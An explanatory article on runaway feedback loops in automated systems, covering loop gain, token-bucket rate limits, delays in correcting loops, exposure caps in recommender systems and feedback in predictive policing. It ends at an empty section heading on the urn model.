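# Friction and rate limits against runaway feedback loops in automated systems

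## How feedback loops run away, and what caps, rate limits and delays do to them

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes part of its own input. Many automated systems contain one. A video site's recommendation program learns from clicks on the videos it chose to show. When a busy server doesn't answer a request, the program that sent it tries again, and the repeated requests help keep the server busy. If each pass through such a loop increases the activity, a small disturbance can become serious before anyone notices it.

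Engineers, regulators and platform companies use several measures to limit runaway feedback loops. An amplification cap limits how much a system may multiply or repeat something, such as the number of chats that may receive one forwarded message. A rate limit restricts the number of actions per unit of time. An intentional delay is a wait added between a decision and its effect. A circuit breaker automatically stops or slows an activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as a trading halt does in a falling stock market. A budget fixes how many steps or retries, or how much money, a process may use before it must stop. Friction is the broader term for any deliberate addition of effort, time or cost that makes an action rarer or slower. Most of these measures work without anyone judging whether a particular message, request or trade is good, which makes them easy to apply but means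 that they also slow harmless activity.

### Loop gain and the size of a cascade

A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is part of a reinforcing loop, which enlarges a change. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or two the loudspeaker howls. A thermostat is part of a correcting loop, which shrinks a change. When the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on, and when the room warms, it turns the heating off.

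Whether the hum becomes a howl or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies a change. Write x(t) for the size of the activity in round t, and g for the gain. Then

x(t+1) = g·x(t),

and after n rounds the activity stands at gⁿ times its starting size. A reinforcing loop grows if g is above 1 and dies out if g is below 1.

| Loop gain g | Activity after 20 rounds (start = 1) | Time to double or halve | Total activity if the loop runs on |
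|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 38 | doubles in 3.8 rounds | no bound |
| 1.08 | about 4.7 | doubles in 9 rounds | no bound |
| 0.96 | about 0.44 | halves in 17 rounds | 25 |

Cutting the gain by 10%, from 1.2 to 1.08, reduces the activity after 20 rounds to about one eighth of what it would have been, because the cut applies again in every round. A 20% cut, to 0.96, ends the growth.

A loop with a gain below 1 still produces something before it fades. One initial action leads on average to g further actions, those lead to g², and so on, which gives a cascade of total size

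S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying the sum S by g gives the same series without its leading 1, so gS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−g). Each initial action therefore becomes two actions in total at g = 0.5, ten at 0.9, and a hundred at 0.99. Even a stable loop can produce many actions, and near the threshold a small drift in the gain can greatly change how many. For example, a rise from 0.96 to 0.98 doubles the average cascade from 25 actions to 50.

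Most loops in automated systems run through several links, some of them human. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a recommender loop with three links. What users engage with changes what the recommender shows them, what they see changes their beliefs and tastes, and these change what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first link. Psychology and society determine the other two, and a designer can do much less about them. In the simple model, though, the gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its links. If the three links multiplied a change by 1.5, 0.8 and 1 (invented numbers), the loop gain would be 1.2. A designer who reduced the first link's gain to 1.2 would lower the loop gain to 0.96 without changing the other two links.

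Exponential growth describes only the early part of a runaway, because no real loop keeps a constant gain forever. The amplifier reaches its maximum volume, an epidemic runs short of people who can still catch the disease, and a recommender, as Stray and colleagues point out, meets users who have limited hours, friends and other sources of information. A limit therefore has to prevent the damage done before saturation. Nobody can tell from a diagram whether a loop's gain exceeds 1. Stray and colleagues found some evidence for each of the three links, mostly with small effects that depended on the setting, but the studies measured such different things that they could not be combined to prove a complete loop.

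### What a limit changes

Some limits lower the gain. Suppose each message leads on average to 1.2 further messages, and a confirmation screen makes one sender in five give up. The gain falls to 0.96 and the cascade dies out. If only one sender in ten gives up, the gain is 1.08 and the cascade keeps growing, but more slowly. The same measure can end a runaway in one setting and only postpone it in another, depending on how far above 1 the gain started.

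A rate limit on the whole system, by contrast, doesn't change the gain until activity reaches the cap. Suppose a loop with g = 1.2 starts from a single action and the system allows at most 100 actions per round. The cap has no effect for 25 rounds. After that the flow stays at 100 actions per round, while without the cap it would pass 9,000 in round 50. The running total by then is about 3,100 actions instead of about 54,600, and it grows linearly, by at most 100 per round, instead of exponentially. But the loop continues. While the cap binds, each round's 100 actions trigger 120 attempts, of which 100 go through, so the effective gain is exactly 1. If the limiter discards the excess, the flow continues at 100 until something else lowers the gain. If it queues the excess, the queue grows by 20 every round, and the system may still be working through it long after the original cause has gone.

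A delay changes only the clock. Epidemiologists have studied this case closely, with their own names for the quantities: the gain is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects, and the length of a round is the generation interval, the time from one person's infection to the infections that this person causes. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that the reproduction number describes spread from one generation to the next and contains no information about speed in calendar time, for which one needs the generation interval as well. If all intervals have the same length T, then, in the form used by *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, the reproduction number equals e^(rT), where r is the growth rate.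 Taking logarithms gives

r = ln(g)/T.

With a gain of g = 1.2, activity doubles every 3.8 minutes if each round lasts one minute, and every 38 minutes if each round lasts ten. A delay has to make each round about 2.4 times as long to slow growth as much as a 10% cut in the gain does, and no delay reduces the growth rate to zero.

A delay by itself also does not change the final size of a cascade. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* notes that the reproduction number carries information about the final size of an epidemic. In the simple model, a cascade with a gain of 0.96 comes to 25 actions whether a round takes a second or a day. A delay reduces the total only if something lowers the gain in the meantime. For example, a moderator may take down a false message, an operator may repair the server, or people may lose interest in a stale story.

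Real measures often combine these effects. A confirmation screen takes a few seconds and leads some people to give up, so it lengthens each round of the loop and lowers the gain. Researchers who count only the final number of shares cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

### The token bucket

The usual way to limit the rate of irregular actions is a token bucket, which allows short bursts up to a fixed size and a fixed average rate after that. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens per second, and any overflow is lost. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the action must wait or fail. Saved tokens let a sender who falls half a second behind catch up, which the simplest rate limit, one action per fixed interval, would not allow.

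In any period of length T, a sender can spend at most the b tokens in the bucket at the start plus the rT tokens that arrive during the period, so it can take at most b + rT actions. *RFC 2211 Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for traffic that needs dependable service, applies the same rule to the amount of data sent over any period. With b = 10 and r = 2 per second, a sender can take up to 10 + 2·60 = 130 actions in the first minute. If it continues at full speed, it can take only 120 in the next minute because it has already spent the initial 10 tokens.

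The networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example in which a bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, while packets of data arrive one millisecond apart. The first five packets pass, although they arrive at three times the permitted average rate. When the sixth arrives, the bucket contains only two thirds of the token it needs, so it fails. The operator can then delay the packet, drop it, or mark it so that routers further along give it lower priority. This choice matters in a feedback loop because a dropped request that the sender automatically repeats becomes new input. Such repeats can build into a retry storm, which swamps the server.

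The setting r controls sustained activity, and b controls how much can happen before the limit takes effect. Operators can limit both peaks and the average by applying two buckets in a row, one with a small store and a high rate for peaks, and the other with a larger store and a low rate for the average. The choice of b also affects ordinary users. Anthropic uses a token bucket for programs that call its Claude language models, and its *Rate limits* warns customers that a limit of 60 requests per minute may in practice mean one request per second. A customer who sends ten requests at once and then nothing for the rest of the minute can get errors while staying far below 60.

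Limiting each sender does not limit the system as a whole. The textbook chapter shows that if N senders each keep to a bucket with rate r and size b, their combined traffic can reach N times both figures. A thousand accounts with the settings from the example above can together perform 130,000 actions in a minute. This is a gap when a loop spreads by drawing in new participants, because N then grows. A limit on each account leaves that growth exponential unless it also lowers the number of new participants each one draws in.

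A rate limit's position also affects whether it relieves congestion. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a site that places its token bucket filter at the receiving end of an overloaded connection. A remote sender transmits 8 megabits per second to a user limited to 2. The filter can discard three quarters of the data, but all of it has already crossed the connection, which stays as full as before. The filter relieves the connection only if the sender receives a signal that its data is not getting through and slows down. Most internet protocols provide this signal, but not all do.

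### Delay in a correcting loop

In a correcting loop, delay can cause the instability that the designer wants to prevent. For example, a person using an unfamiliar shower finds the water cold and turns the tap towards hot. Nothing happens for some seconds, so they turn it further, and then the water scalds them.

Let x be the distance from the target, k the strength of the correction and d the delay, so that the system reacts to where it stood d minutes ago:

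dx/dt = −k·x(t−d).

Without the delay, x shrinks smoothly to zero for any positive k. With the delay, its behaviour depends on the product k·d. At the boundary between stability and instability, x swings forever with constant size, so we can substitute x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. The left side of the equation becomes −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side −k·cos(ωt − ωd). The two sides agree if ωd = π/2, which turns the delayed cosine into a sine, and ω = k. Hence k·d = π/2, about 1.57, and one full swing lasts four times the delay. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) reports the same boundary and period for a biological system. The swings persist because a correction that arrives a quarter of a swing late is strongest just as x passes through the target, so it pushes x out the other side.

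*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes the behavior on either side of that boundary. Up to k·d = 1/e, about 0.37, a system that starts from a constant displacement returns to its target without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots repeatedly, but the swings die away. Above 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With k = 1 per minute, the longest delay that avoids overshooting is about 22 seconds. A one-minute delay produces fading swings, and a two-minute delay produces growing ones. Halving the strength of the correction reduces k·d to 1 for the two-minute delay, which makes the system stable again but weakens its response to every disturbance.

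The π/2 boundary applies to a fixed delay. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a loop is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable with delays that vary around the same average. A designer who knows only the average delay can therefore use π/2 as a conservative boundary.

Epidemic control is a real example with both kinds of loop: infection reinforces itself, and a government corrects it by tightening restrictions when infections rise. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) models a government that sets its restrictions according to how far new infections exceeded a target d days earlier. The delay arises because people take tests days after infection, officials wait for a trend to show in averaged figures, and new rules need time to take effect. For small departures from the target, the model reduces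 to the equation above, with k equal to 1 divided by the average time that a person stays infectious. The study assumes that this time is eight days for COVID-19, so control is stable only if the total delay stays below π/2 times 8, or about 12.6 days. Smoothing the figures with a moving average lowers the limit on the fixed delay, bringing it closer to eight days as the smoothing gets heavier.

Control by hospital occupancy relies on a signal that is easier to measure but arrives later. Galante and colleagues simulated it for a population the size of Italy's and varied the number of hospital patients at which the strictest restrictions apply. Lowering that threshold from 50,000 patients to 30,000 cut deaths from 42,200 to 35,900. It also cut the economic cost by between 9% and 42%, depending on how steeply the cost rises with strictness, because earlier action damped the swings. Lowering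 it further to 20,000 cut deaths to 25,300 but raised the economic cost slightly. The model simplifies behaviour, but its results suggest that where a late reaction causes large swings, a tighter limit can reduce both deaths and economic cost, up to a point.

The same applies to limits in software and markets. A limit that a person or program adjusts in response to measurements is a correcting loop. If the measurements are old, the limit can tighten after a surge has already passed and loosen just as the next one begins. A fixed cap doesn't respond to measurements, so it cannot oscillate on its own.

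### What limits cost

Four costs count against any limit: lost speed, lost output, false positives and effort for users.

The most obvious drawback of limits and delays is lost speed. A delay that holds up a rumour also holds up a flood warning, unless someone can tell them apart in advance. But a limit can sometimes increase speed by sacrificing capacity. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* discusses a site whose connection can carry 1,000 kilobits per second but which deliberately admits only 900. This stops long queues from building up at the provider's end, so phone calls do not have to wait behind large downloads.

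Lost output is useful activity that a limit prevents. When each sender has its own token bucket, other senders can't use an idle sender's allowance, even if they have work waiting. Coarse limits lose more output than finely adjusted ones. Galante and colleagues compared smoothly adjusted epidemic restrictions with a more practicable scheme of six alert levels, which officials review weekly and may not lower for at least three weeks. Over three simulated years, the six-level scheme had fewer deaths (68,700 against 78,800), but its economic cost was 16% higher if cost rises in proportion to strictness and almost three times as high if cost rises with the cube of strictness. They also prove that when cost rises more and more steeply with strictness, the cheapest way to keep infections from rising above their present level is to hold the reproduction number steady at 1. The daily cost of doing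 so is the same whether infections are few or many, as long as most of the population remains susceptible, which favours acting while infections are still few.

A false positive occurs when a limit slows or stops harmless or useful activity. How often this happens depends on how rare real runaways are and how good the trigger is. Suppose one burst of activity in a thousand is a true runaway, and a circuit breaker catches every runaway but also trips on 1% of the harmless bursts. It will stop about ten harmless bursts for each real runaway. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a runaway does and how easily people can resume after a mistaken stop.

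Friction takes little effort from each user, and the total is easy to overlook. A three-second confirmation screen shown before each of 100 million shares a day takes up about 83,000 hours daily. Better design can remove only part of this, because when the screen lowers the gain, it does so by annoying some people enough that they don't share. Users may also learn to click through without reading, and then the screen still takes up their time while its effect on the gain wears off.

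## Limits on how often a recommender system shows an item

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a catalogue that may hold millions. It estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate, shows the candidates with the highest scores and records what the user does. The platform retrains the system on these records, and the retrained system picks the next items. An item that did well in one round is shown more often in the next, which gives it more chances to collect clicks.

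This loop can make a chance difference permanent even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose users would click on videos A and B 25% of the time each. In a first trial of 20 showings each, A happens to get six clicks and B four, so the system estimates click rates of 30% for A and 20% for B and shows only A from then on. As data accumulate, the estimate for A falls to about 25%, but the estimate for B stays at 20% because B gets no more showings.

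Repeated exposure may also change what people like. A user who sees many cooking videos may become more interested in cooking, click on more of them, and so be shown even more. An exposure cap is an amplification cap that acts on this loop by limiting how many times the system may show one item, usually to one person.

### Concentration and narrowing in simulations

Outside researchers can rarely watch a platform retrain its system for months, so most evidence on the whole feedback loop comes from simulations. In an early one, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each interval. They compared systems trained once with systems retrained at every interval. The loop made users' choices more alike without making the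 choices better for them, and more rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour converged most.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two further years with eight recommendation algorithms, retraining each one every month. They set an adoption rate, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), for how often a simulated user took an item from the system's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items get equal shares and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly everything.

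At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates spread their consumption more evenly, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. Overall demand on Amazon became more concentrated. Under one algorithm, the coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. With the same algorithm, for example, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. Overall concentration on Last.fm changed only mildly.

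At every fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell month after month in both datasets. Users who relied more on recommendations started with more varied purchases, then narrowed along a similar path. An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), had concluded that the loop broadens individual purchases. The 2026 paper attributes such findings to comparisons made at the end of a run, which hide changes over time.

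The recommender cannot be the whole cause of this narrowing, because the narrowing also occurred at an adoption rate of 0. In the model, a user who chooses independently draws 40% of the candidates from currently popular items and another 40% from items the user has often consumed, which creates a reinforcing loop even without a recommender. The simulations provide stronger evidence that the recommender contributes to collective concentration, at least on Amazon, where concentration rose with adoption.

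Newer kinds of recommender weaken the narrowing without removing it. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate thousands of shoppers, who each picked one item from a list of five in each of 15 rounds. The recommenders were retrained after every round. Some were conventional systems, which score each item separately, and others were generative ones, which produce an item as a sequence of codes, much as a language model produces words. The range of product categories shown to each user shrank in nearly every setting, but generally more slowly with the generative systems. For office products, the researchers also measured the overlap between two users' lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of five with one item in common score 0.11. In the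 last round, average overlap was lower for the two generative systems (0.11 and 0.06) than for the two conventional ones (0.22 and 0.14). The simulated shoppers could not choose anything outside the list, which probably makes the loop tighter than it is in a real shop.

### Why repeated showing can drive interest to an extreme

The theoretical case for exposure caps comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Their model follows a single user. A number μₜ(a) stands for the user's interest in item a at step t, and it is large and positive for things the user loves and negative for things the user dislikes. At each step the system shows l items, the user clicks on some of them or none, and the user's interest in the items shown may change in response. The distance between present and original interests is

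‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² ),

where the sum runs over all items. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance exceeds every bound at some time or other, even if it comes back in between. It is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays beyond any bound one cares to name.

To separate the user's part from the recommender's, Jiang and colleagues suppose that the system shows the same item forever. The change in interest at each step depends on its present level and on chance. In their first theorem, they prove that interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level at and above which it always has a chance of rising, and at and below which it always has a chance of falling. (A continuity condition excludes odd cases.) The proof takes any band from −B to B. From any point inside the band, the next step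 has a probability of at least some small ε of carrying interest outwards by at least ε. A run of n = 1 + B/ε such steps is enough to leave the band, so the chance of leaving within n steps is at least εⁿ. The chance of still being inside after k runs of n steps is therefore at most (1 − εⁿ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

Weak degeneracy is easy to satisfy. A user's interest can satisfy it even while returning towards its starting point after every disturbance, as long as random disturbances are occasionally large enough. Such a user would stay close to their original taste nearly all the time, and few people would call that a runaway.

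The second theorem is closer to the usual worry, because in it interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. It adds the conditions that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from zero in either direction, the average step points away from zero by more than some fixed amount. Each time interest leaves a wide enough band around zero, it has a better than even chance of never returning, so it eventually leaves for good.

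A deterministic version of the model shows the connection with loop gain. If interest changes with each showing according to μₜ₊₁ = (1+k)·μₜ + b, each showing multiplies its distance from the balance point −b/k by 1 + k. For k between −2 and 0, interest settles at the balance point, however often the system shows the item. For positive k, the distance grows exponentially. With k = 0.01, it doubles after 70 showings and reaches 2.7 times its initial value after 100.

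Jiang and colleagues conclude that if interest in an item behaves in this way, a system can prevent degeneracy only by showing the item a finite number of times. If the system keeps showing it, a designer can influence only how fast degeneracy develops. Since a platform can hardly tell which items these are, the safe rule is to limit how many times it shows each item.

It is unclear whether real tastes satisfy the conditions. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings in which earlier researchers had found narrowing, but the results were inconclusive and depended on how they inferred interest from the ratings.

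### Five algorithms and the effect of randomness

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The user clicks on an item with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item, so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance. Interest changes by +δ if the user clicks on the item and by −δ if the system shows it and the user doesn't click. Each item has its own δ, chosen at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and initial interests lie between −1 and 1. The five algorithms differ in how they choose which items to show.

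| Algorithm | How it picks five items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | highest δ | fastest by far |
| Oracle | highest current interest, which it knows exactly | second |
| Thompson sampling | draws a plausible click rate for each item, given its record, and takes the highest | third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | unshown items first, then the highest average click rate plus a bonus for items with few showings | fourth |
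| Random | by lot | slowest |

The expected change in interest from one showing is p·δ − (1−p)·δ = δ·(2p − 1). If δ is positive, interest above zero tends to rise and interest below zero tends to fall, which is a reinforcing loop. The formula supports runaway interest only for the half of the items with positive δ, although Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item runs to an extreme. For the other items, a click lowers interest and pulls it back towards zero, as when someone tires of a song. An algorithm that favours items with high interest soon drops these and fills its slots with items that have positive δ. Both Thompson sampling and UCB quickly narrowed the showings to the five most strongly reinforced items.

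In this model, the Optimal Oracle maximises both long-run clicks and drift, because the items that raise the user's interest fastest are also the ones the user ends up clicking every time. A platform that judged recommenders by clicks alone would prefer this one.

Random choice slows the drift by spreading the showings across more items. Suppose every showing moved interest in an item by the same amount d, always in the same direction. A system that shows the same five items for t steps moves interest in each by d·t, a total distance of √5·d·t, or about 2.2·d·t. If the system instead picks five items at random from 100 at each step, each item gets about t/20 showings, and the total distance is about √100·d·t/20, or 0.5·d·t. Random choice makes the drift about 4.5 times slower but does not stop it.

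A little randomness can speed up drift. Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep showing the items the user liked best at the start, which may not be the ones that drift fastest. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to its scores, drift accelerated because the system found faster-drifting items and kept showing them. Increasing the noise beyond that slowed the drift. Exploration therefore helps if it is strong enough to spread recommendations across many items and continues after the system has found what works.

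In tests with pools of 10 to 10,000 items, a larger pool also slowed the drift under random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling. The effect was largest for UCB because it needs 2,000 steps to show all 10,000 items once. Drift was faster under the two Oracles because a larger pool contained more extreme items to find.

### The price of a cap in new items

A cap on showings uses up the catalogue. Suppose the system fills l slots per step and may show each item at most c times. By step t it has filled l·t slots. If M(t) is the number of items that have been available by then, these can fill at most c·M(t) slots, so

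M(t) ≥ l·t/c.

If a recommender fills five slots at each step and can show each item at most 100 times, the pool must hold at least t/20 items by step t, or gain one new item every 20 steps in the long run. The simulation's 100 items would allow 10,000 showings and run out after 2,000 of the 5,000 steps.

A stricter cap allows less drift but requires more items. In the simulated model, showing an item c times can change a user's interest in it by at most 0.01·c. The last column below shows the highest click probability an item could reach if the user started out indifferent to it.

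| Cap c | One new item needed every | Items needed for 5,000 steps | Largest change in interest | Click probability, from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 steps | 2,500 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 20 steps | 250 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | 200 steps | 25 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Jiang and colleagues also give linear growth of the pool as a necessary condition. A fixed cap on the number of times each item is shown does require it, but their reason, that a system with a slower-growing pool must show some item infinitely often, is not strictly correct. The system could show the first item once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, and retire each afterwards. No item would be shown infinitely often, but the number of showings per item would rise without limit, and so would the possible drift.

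Jiang and colleagues simulated growing pools over 10,000 steps to test whether new items alone would stop the drift. A pool that grew with the square root of time (from 100 items to 600) stopped it under random choice and nearly stopped it under UCB. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, with one new item for every slot. Both Oracles drifted at every growth rate because they could keep showing the items they ranked highest. A recommender that predicts interest more accurately can therefore rely less on a large catalogue and has more need of a cap. The simulations did not include a cap, so the case for its benefit rests on the theory.

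A large platform can easily add one new item every 20 steps if the items are single videos or posts. But an "item" in the model can also be a category, and a platform can't invent a replacement for cooking each time a user has seen 100 cooking videos. For categories it would have to use a cap that renews, such as ten showings a day, which is a rate limit. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a renewing cap only slows the drift, because the showings never end. If interest fades between showings, the cap also limits the total drift. Suppose ten showings a day each raise interest by at most 0.01, and 5% of the accumulated change fades every day. Interest can then rise to at most 10·0.01/0.05 = 2 units above the start, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. Halving the cap halves this ceiling.

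When a cap blocks an item, the system also has to replace it with one that the user wants. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) tested the effect of a shortage on a production platform. All groups had the same recommendation policy, but some had a smaller supply of new and little-known posts. In those groups, views of such posts fell by only 1.2%, while ten-second views fell by 16.7% and completed views by 19%. People still opened the posts, but the posts matched their interests less well. The test measured the effect of a smaller supply, so a cap would cause a similar loss only if it used up new posts faster than good ones arrived.

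A system could draw on the many items it scores highly but never shows. *From Waste to Discovery*, a 2026 paper on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, describes a method that uses these items to introduce users to new product categories, and suggests that it would work for newly added items too. The method depends on how well the system scores items for which it has no clicks, and it helps users less when their scores are poor. People also differ in how much novelty they want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a point beyond which more unfamiliar items bring no benefit, and that averages over all users can hide the harm to those who have passed it.

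### What a cap per person leaves untouched

A cap on showings to each person does not limit an item's total audience. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. The system never offered anyone the same item twice, which is in effect the strictest possible cap. Popularity was still unstable. The same item could become a hit in one run and go almost unnoticed in another, because early clicks by some users determined what the system offered to the rest. Occasionally recommending random items made popularity more stable and the predictions more accurate. In the example of videos A and B, random showings would reveal that B is as good as A.

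Limits on popularity act directly on this collective loop. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines recommenders built on language models, which learn from a reward for each recommendation. Part of the reward is the same for all users and reflects an item's average score. In a test with beauty products, subtracting this part raised the number of different items that appeared in first place from 837 to 1,830. A milder version subtracted only the portion of the average above a ceiling. Across the settings tested, applying it to just the top 1% of items achieved between 27% and 44% of the gain in variety from full subtraction, and applying it to the top 10% achieved between 63% and 77%.

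Limiting how often popular items are shown may also suppress items that are popular because they are good. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated groups of accounts that click on chosen items to get them recommended to other people. When the system ranked items by popularity, the clicking raised these items' share of ordinary users' recommendations by 47 percentage points in a music dataset. It had practically no effect under random ranking. Lowering the scores of popular items gave uneven protection, partly because it also penalised items that had become popular without coordinated clicking. A penalty on synchronised clicking worked in every setting, but the simulation assumed that the system could detect synchronisation without error.

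### Slower learning and demotion

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that Jiang and colleagues left out two essential features of real recommenders. Jiang and colleagues' theorems do not specify how the system selects items, and they treat items as independent, whereas a real system uses a click on one cooking video to predict that the user may like others. Kalimeris and colleagues therefore analysed matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The method multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds the products to get the item's score. Items with higher scores are more likely to appear.

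Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users are a bit more likely to enjoy items the system scores positively than it predicts, and a bit less likely to enjoy items it scores negatively. The effect is strongest for moderate opinions and fades for firm ones. After each response, the system adjusts the list of numbers that represents the user to match. They prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences, and that any other user moves further from it at every step. In terms of loop gain, each update multiplies the user's list of numbers by a matrix whose factors all exceed 1.

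Two kinds of remedy were tested in simulations with 100,000 items, 1% of which belonged to a problematic type. One of them, global demotion, removes such items for everyone. This lowered the starting level of problematic recommendations, but even after the items' share had fallen to 0.1%, the system recommended the remaining ones more and more often to interested users. Clicks on harmless items that resembled them led the system towards the problematic type.

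Personalised demotion instead changes what one user sees. One form is a lower learning rate, so the system adjusts less to each response. Kalimeris and colleagues compared a constant rate with two that declined over time and one that was lower for preferences that were already strong. The systems that adjusted less amplified preferences more slowly and kept recommendations more varied. Since the proof holds for any learning rates, this too delays the drift but does not end it. A lower rate also makes the system as slow to adapt to a real change in a user's taste as it is to follow a passing interest.

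Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a field experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. Changing the learning rate of a live system was not feasible, so they lowered the scores of videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. They selected users who had seen many of these videos, with the videos making up more than 25% of what each user saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users they multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1, and a control group of the same size kept the normal scores. Over three weeks the treated group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%.

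The limit did not reduce engagement and even raised it slightly. But it applied to people with very high exposure and to material that many of them may not have wanted. A cap on football or cooking videos for people who enjoy them could turn out differently. Three weeks is also short for a process that is supposed to change tastes, and the experiment measured what people saw and did, not what they had come to like.

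### Caps in use and the evidence on their cost

Hard caps on repetition are routine in advertising. Google's *Frequency capping* explains that an advertiser can limit how many times one person sees a display campaign per day, week or month. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, gives a rough idea of how a cap affects clicks. To choose its advertisements, the research team tested them on Facebook with and without a cap of one showing per person. Without the cap, people saw each banner about twice on average, and a larger share of those reached clicked on it. A second showing gives a person another chance to click, so a cap is almost certain to lower that share. The share also doesn't reflect annoyance or what else could have filled the slot, and the tests had different audiences.

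It is hard to find a public field experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests a cap on how often a recommender repeats an item or topic and reports how much engagement the platform lost, though companies have published results for related measures.

The closest example is a Meta system described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which lets people on Instagram and Facebook read and edit a list of their inferred interests. If someone adds painting, the system looks for painting videos and promotes them, which could flood the feed. To prevent this, it counts how much the person has recently seen on each interest and reduces promotion when the count is high. The count decays with time, and when it gets low enough the system can look for fresh videos on the subject again. This damping adds a correcting loop around the reinforcing one. The reinforcing loop still operates, because the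 person's reactions go into the training data, so the system may learn to show painting videos without any promotion. The damping is also softer than a cap, since it reduces the extra promotion for a topic but sets no maximum. The published experiments mostly measure whether people receive enough of an interest they have just added. For example, removing the dedicated search for matching videos cut same-day delivery by 13.7 percentage points. The experiments do not isolate the damping's effect on engagement.

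Google limits how long an item can be shown rather than how often each person sees it. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos with hundreds of millions of daily users. The filter removes an item once newer coverage has superseded it, or once it has probably received most of the visits it will ever get. The second rule uses a prediction from the item's content, so the system doesn't have to wait for clicks to decline. In online experiments the filter increased engagement, and over two years users' complaints about stale content fell by 54.9%. Removing items can evidently do more good than harm if they have lost their value and good replacements are available. An exposure cap is harder to justify because it would also remove items that the user still wants to see.

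A platform could measure how much engagement a limit loses by withholding items from a random group of users. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) reports that Netflix did this with rows of titles on its home page to check a method that uses existing records, rather than an experiment, to estimate how much viewing would be lost without a row. Across 11 such experiments, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. The same approach could compare a capped feed with an uncapped one, although a test of a few weeks would show the immediate loss of clicks much more clearly than any slow change in users' tastes.

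## Discarding part of the data in predictive policing

Place-based predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, and a police force sends officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. The officers add the incidents they find there to the records, which raises the next forecast for the same areas. Because officers discover little crime on streets they never patrol, patrols can keep returning to one area even if another has just as much crime.

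Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, demonstrated this feedback loop with the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors at the time. They ran it on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, the gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

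*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why these loops occur. As a remedy, it proposes withholding some discovered incidents from the forecasting software, in a proportion that depends on where officers found them.

### The urn model

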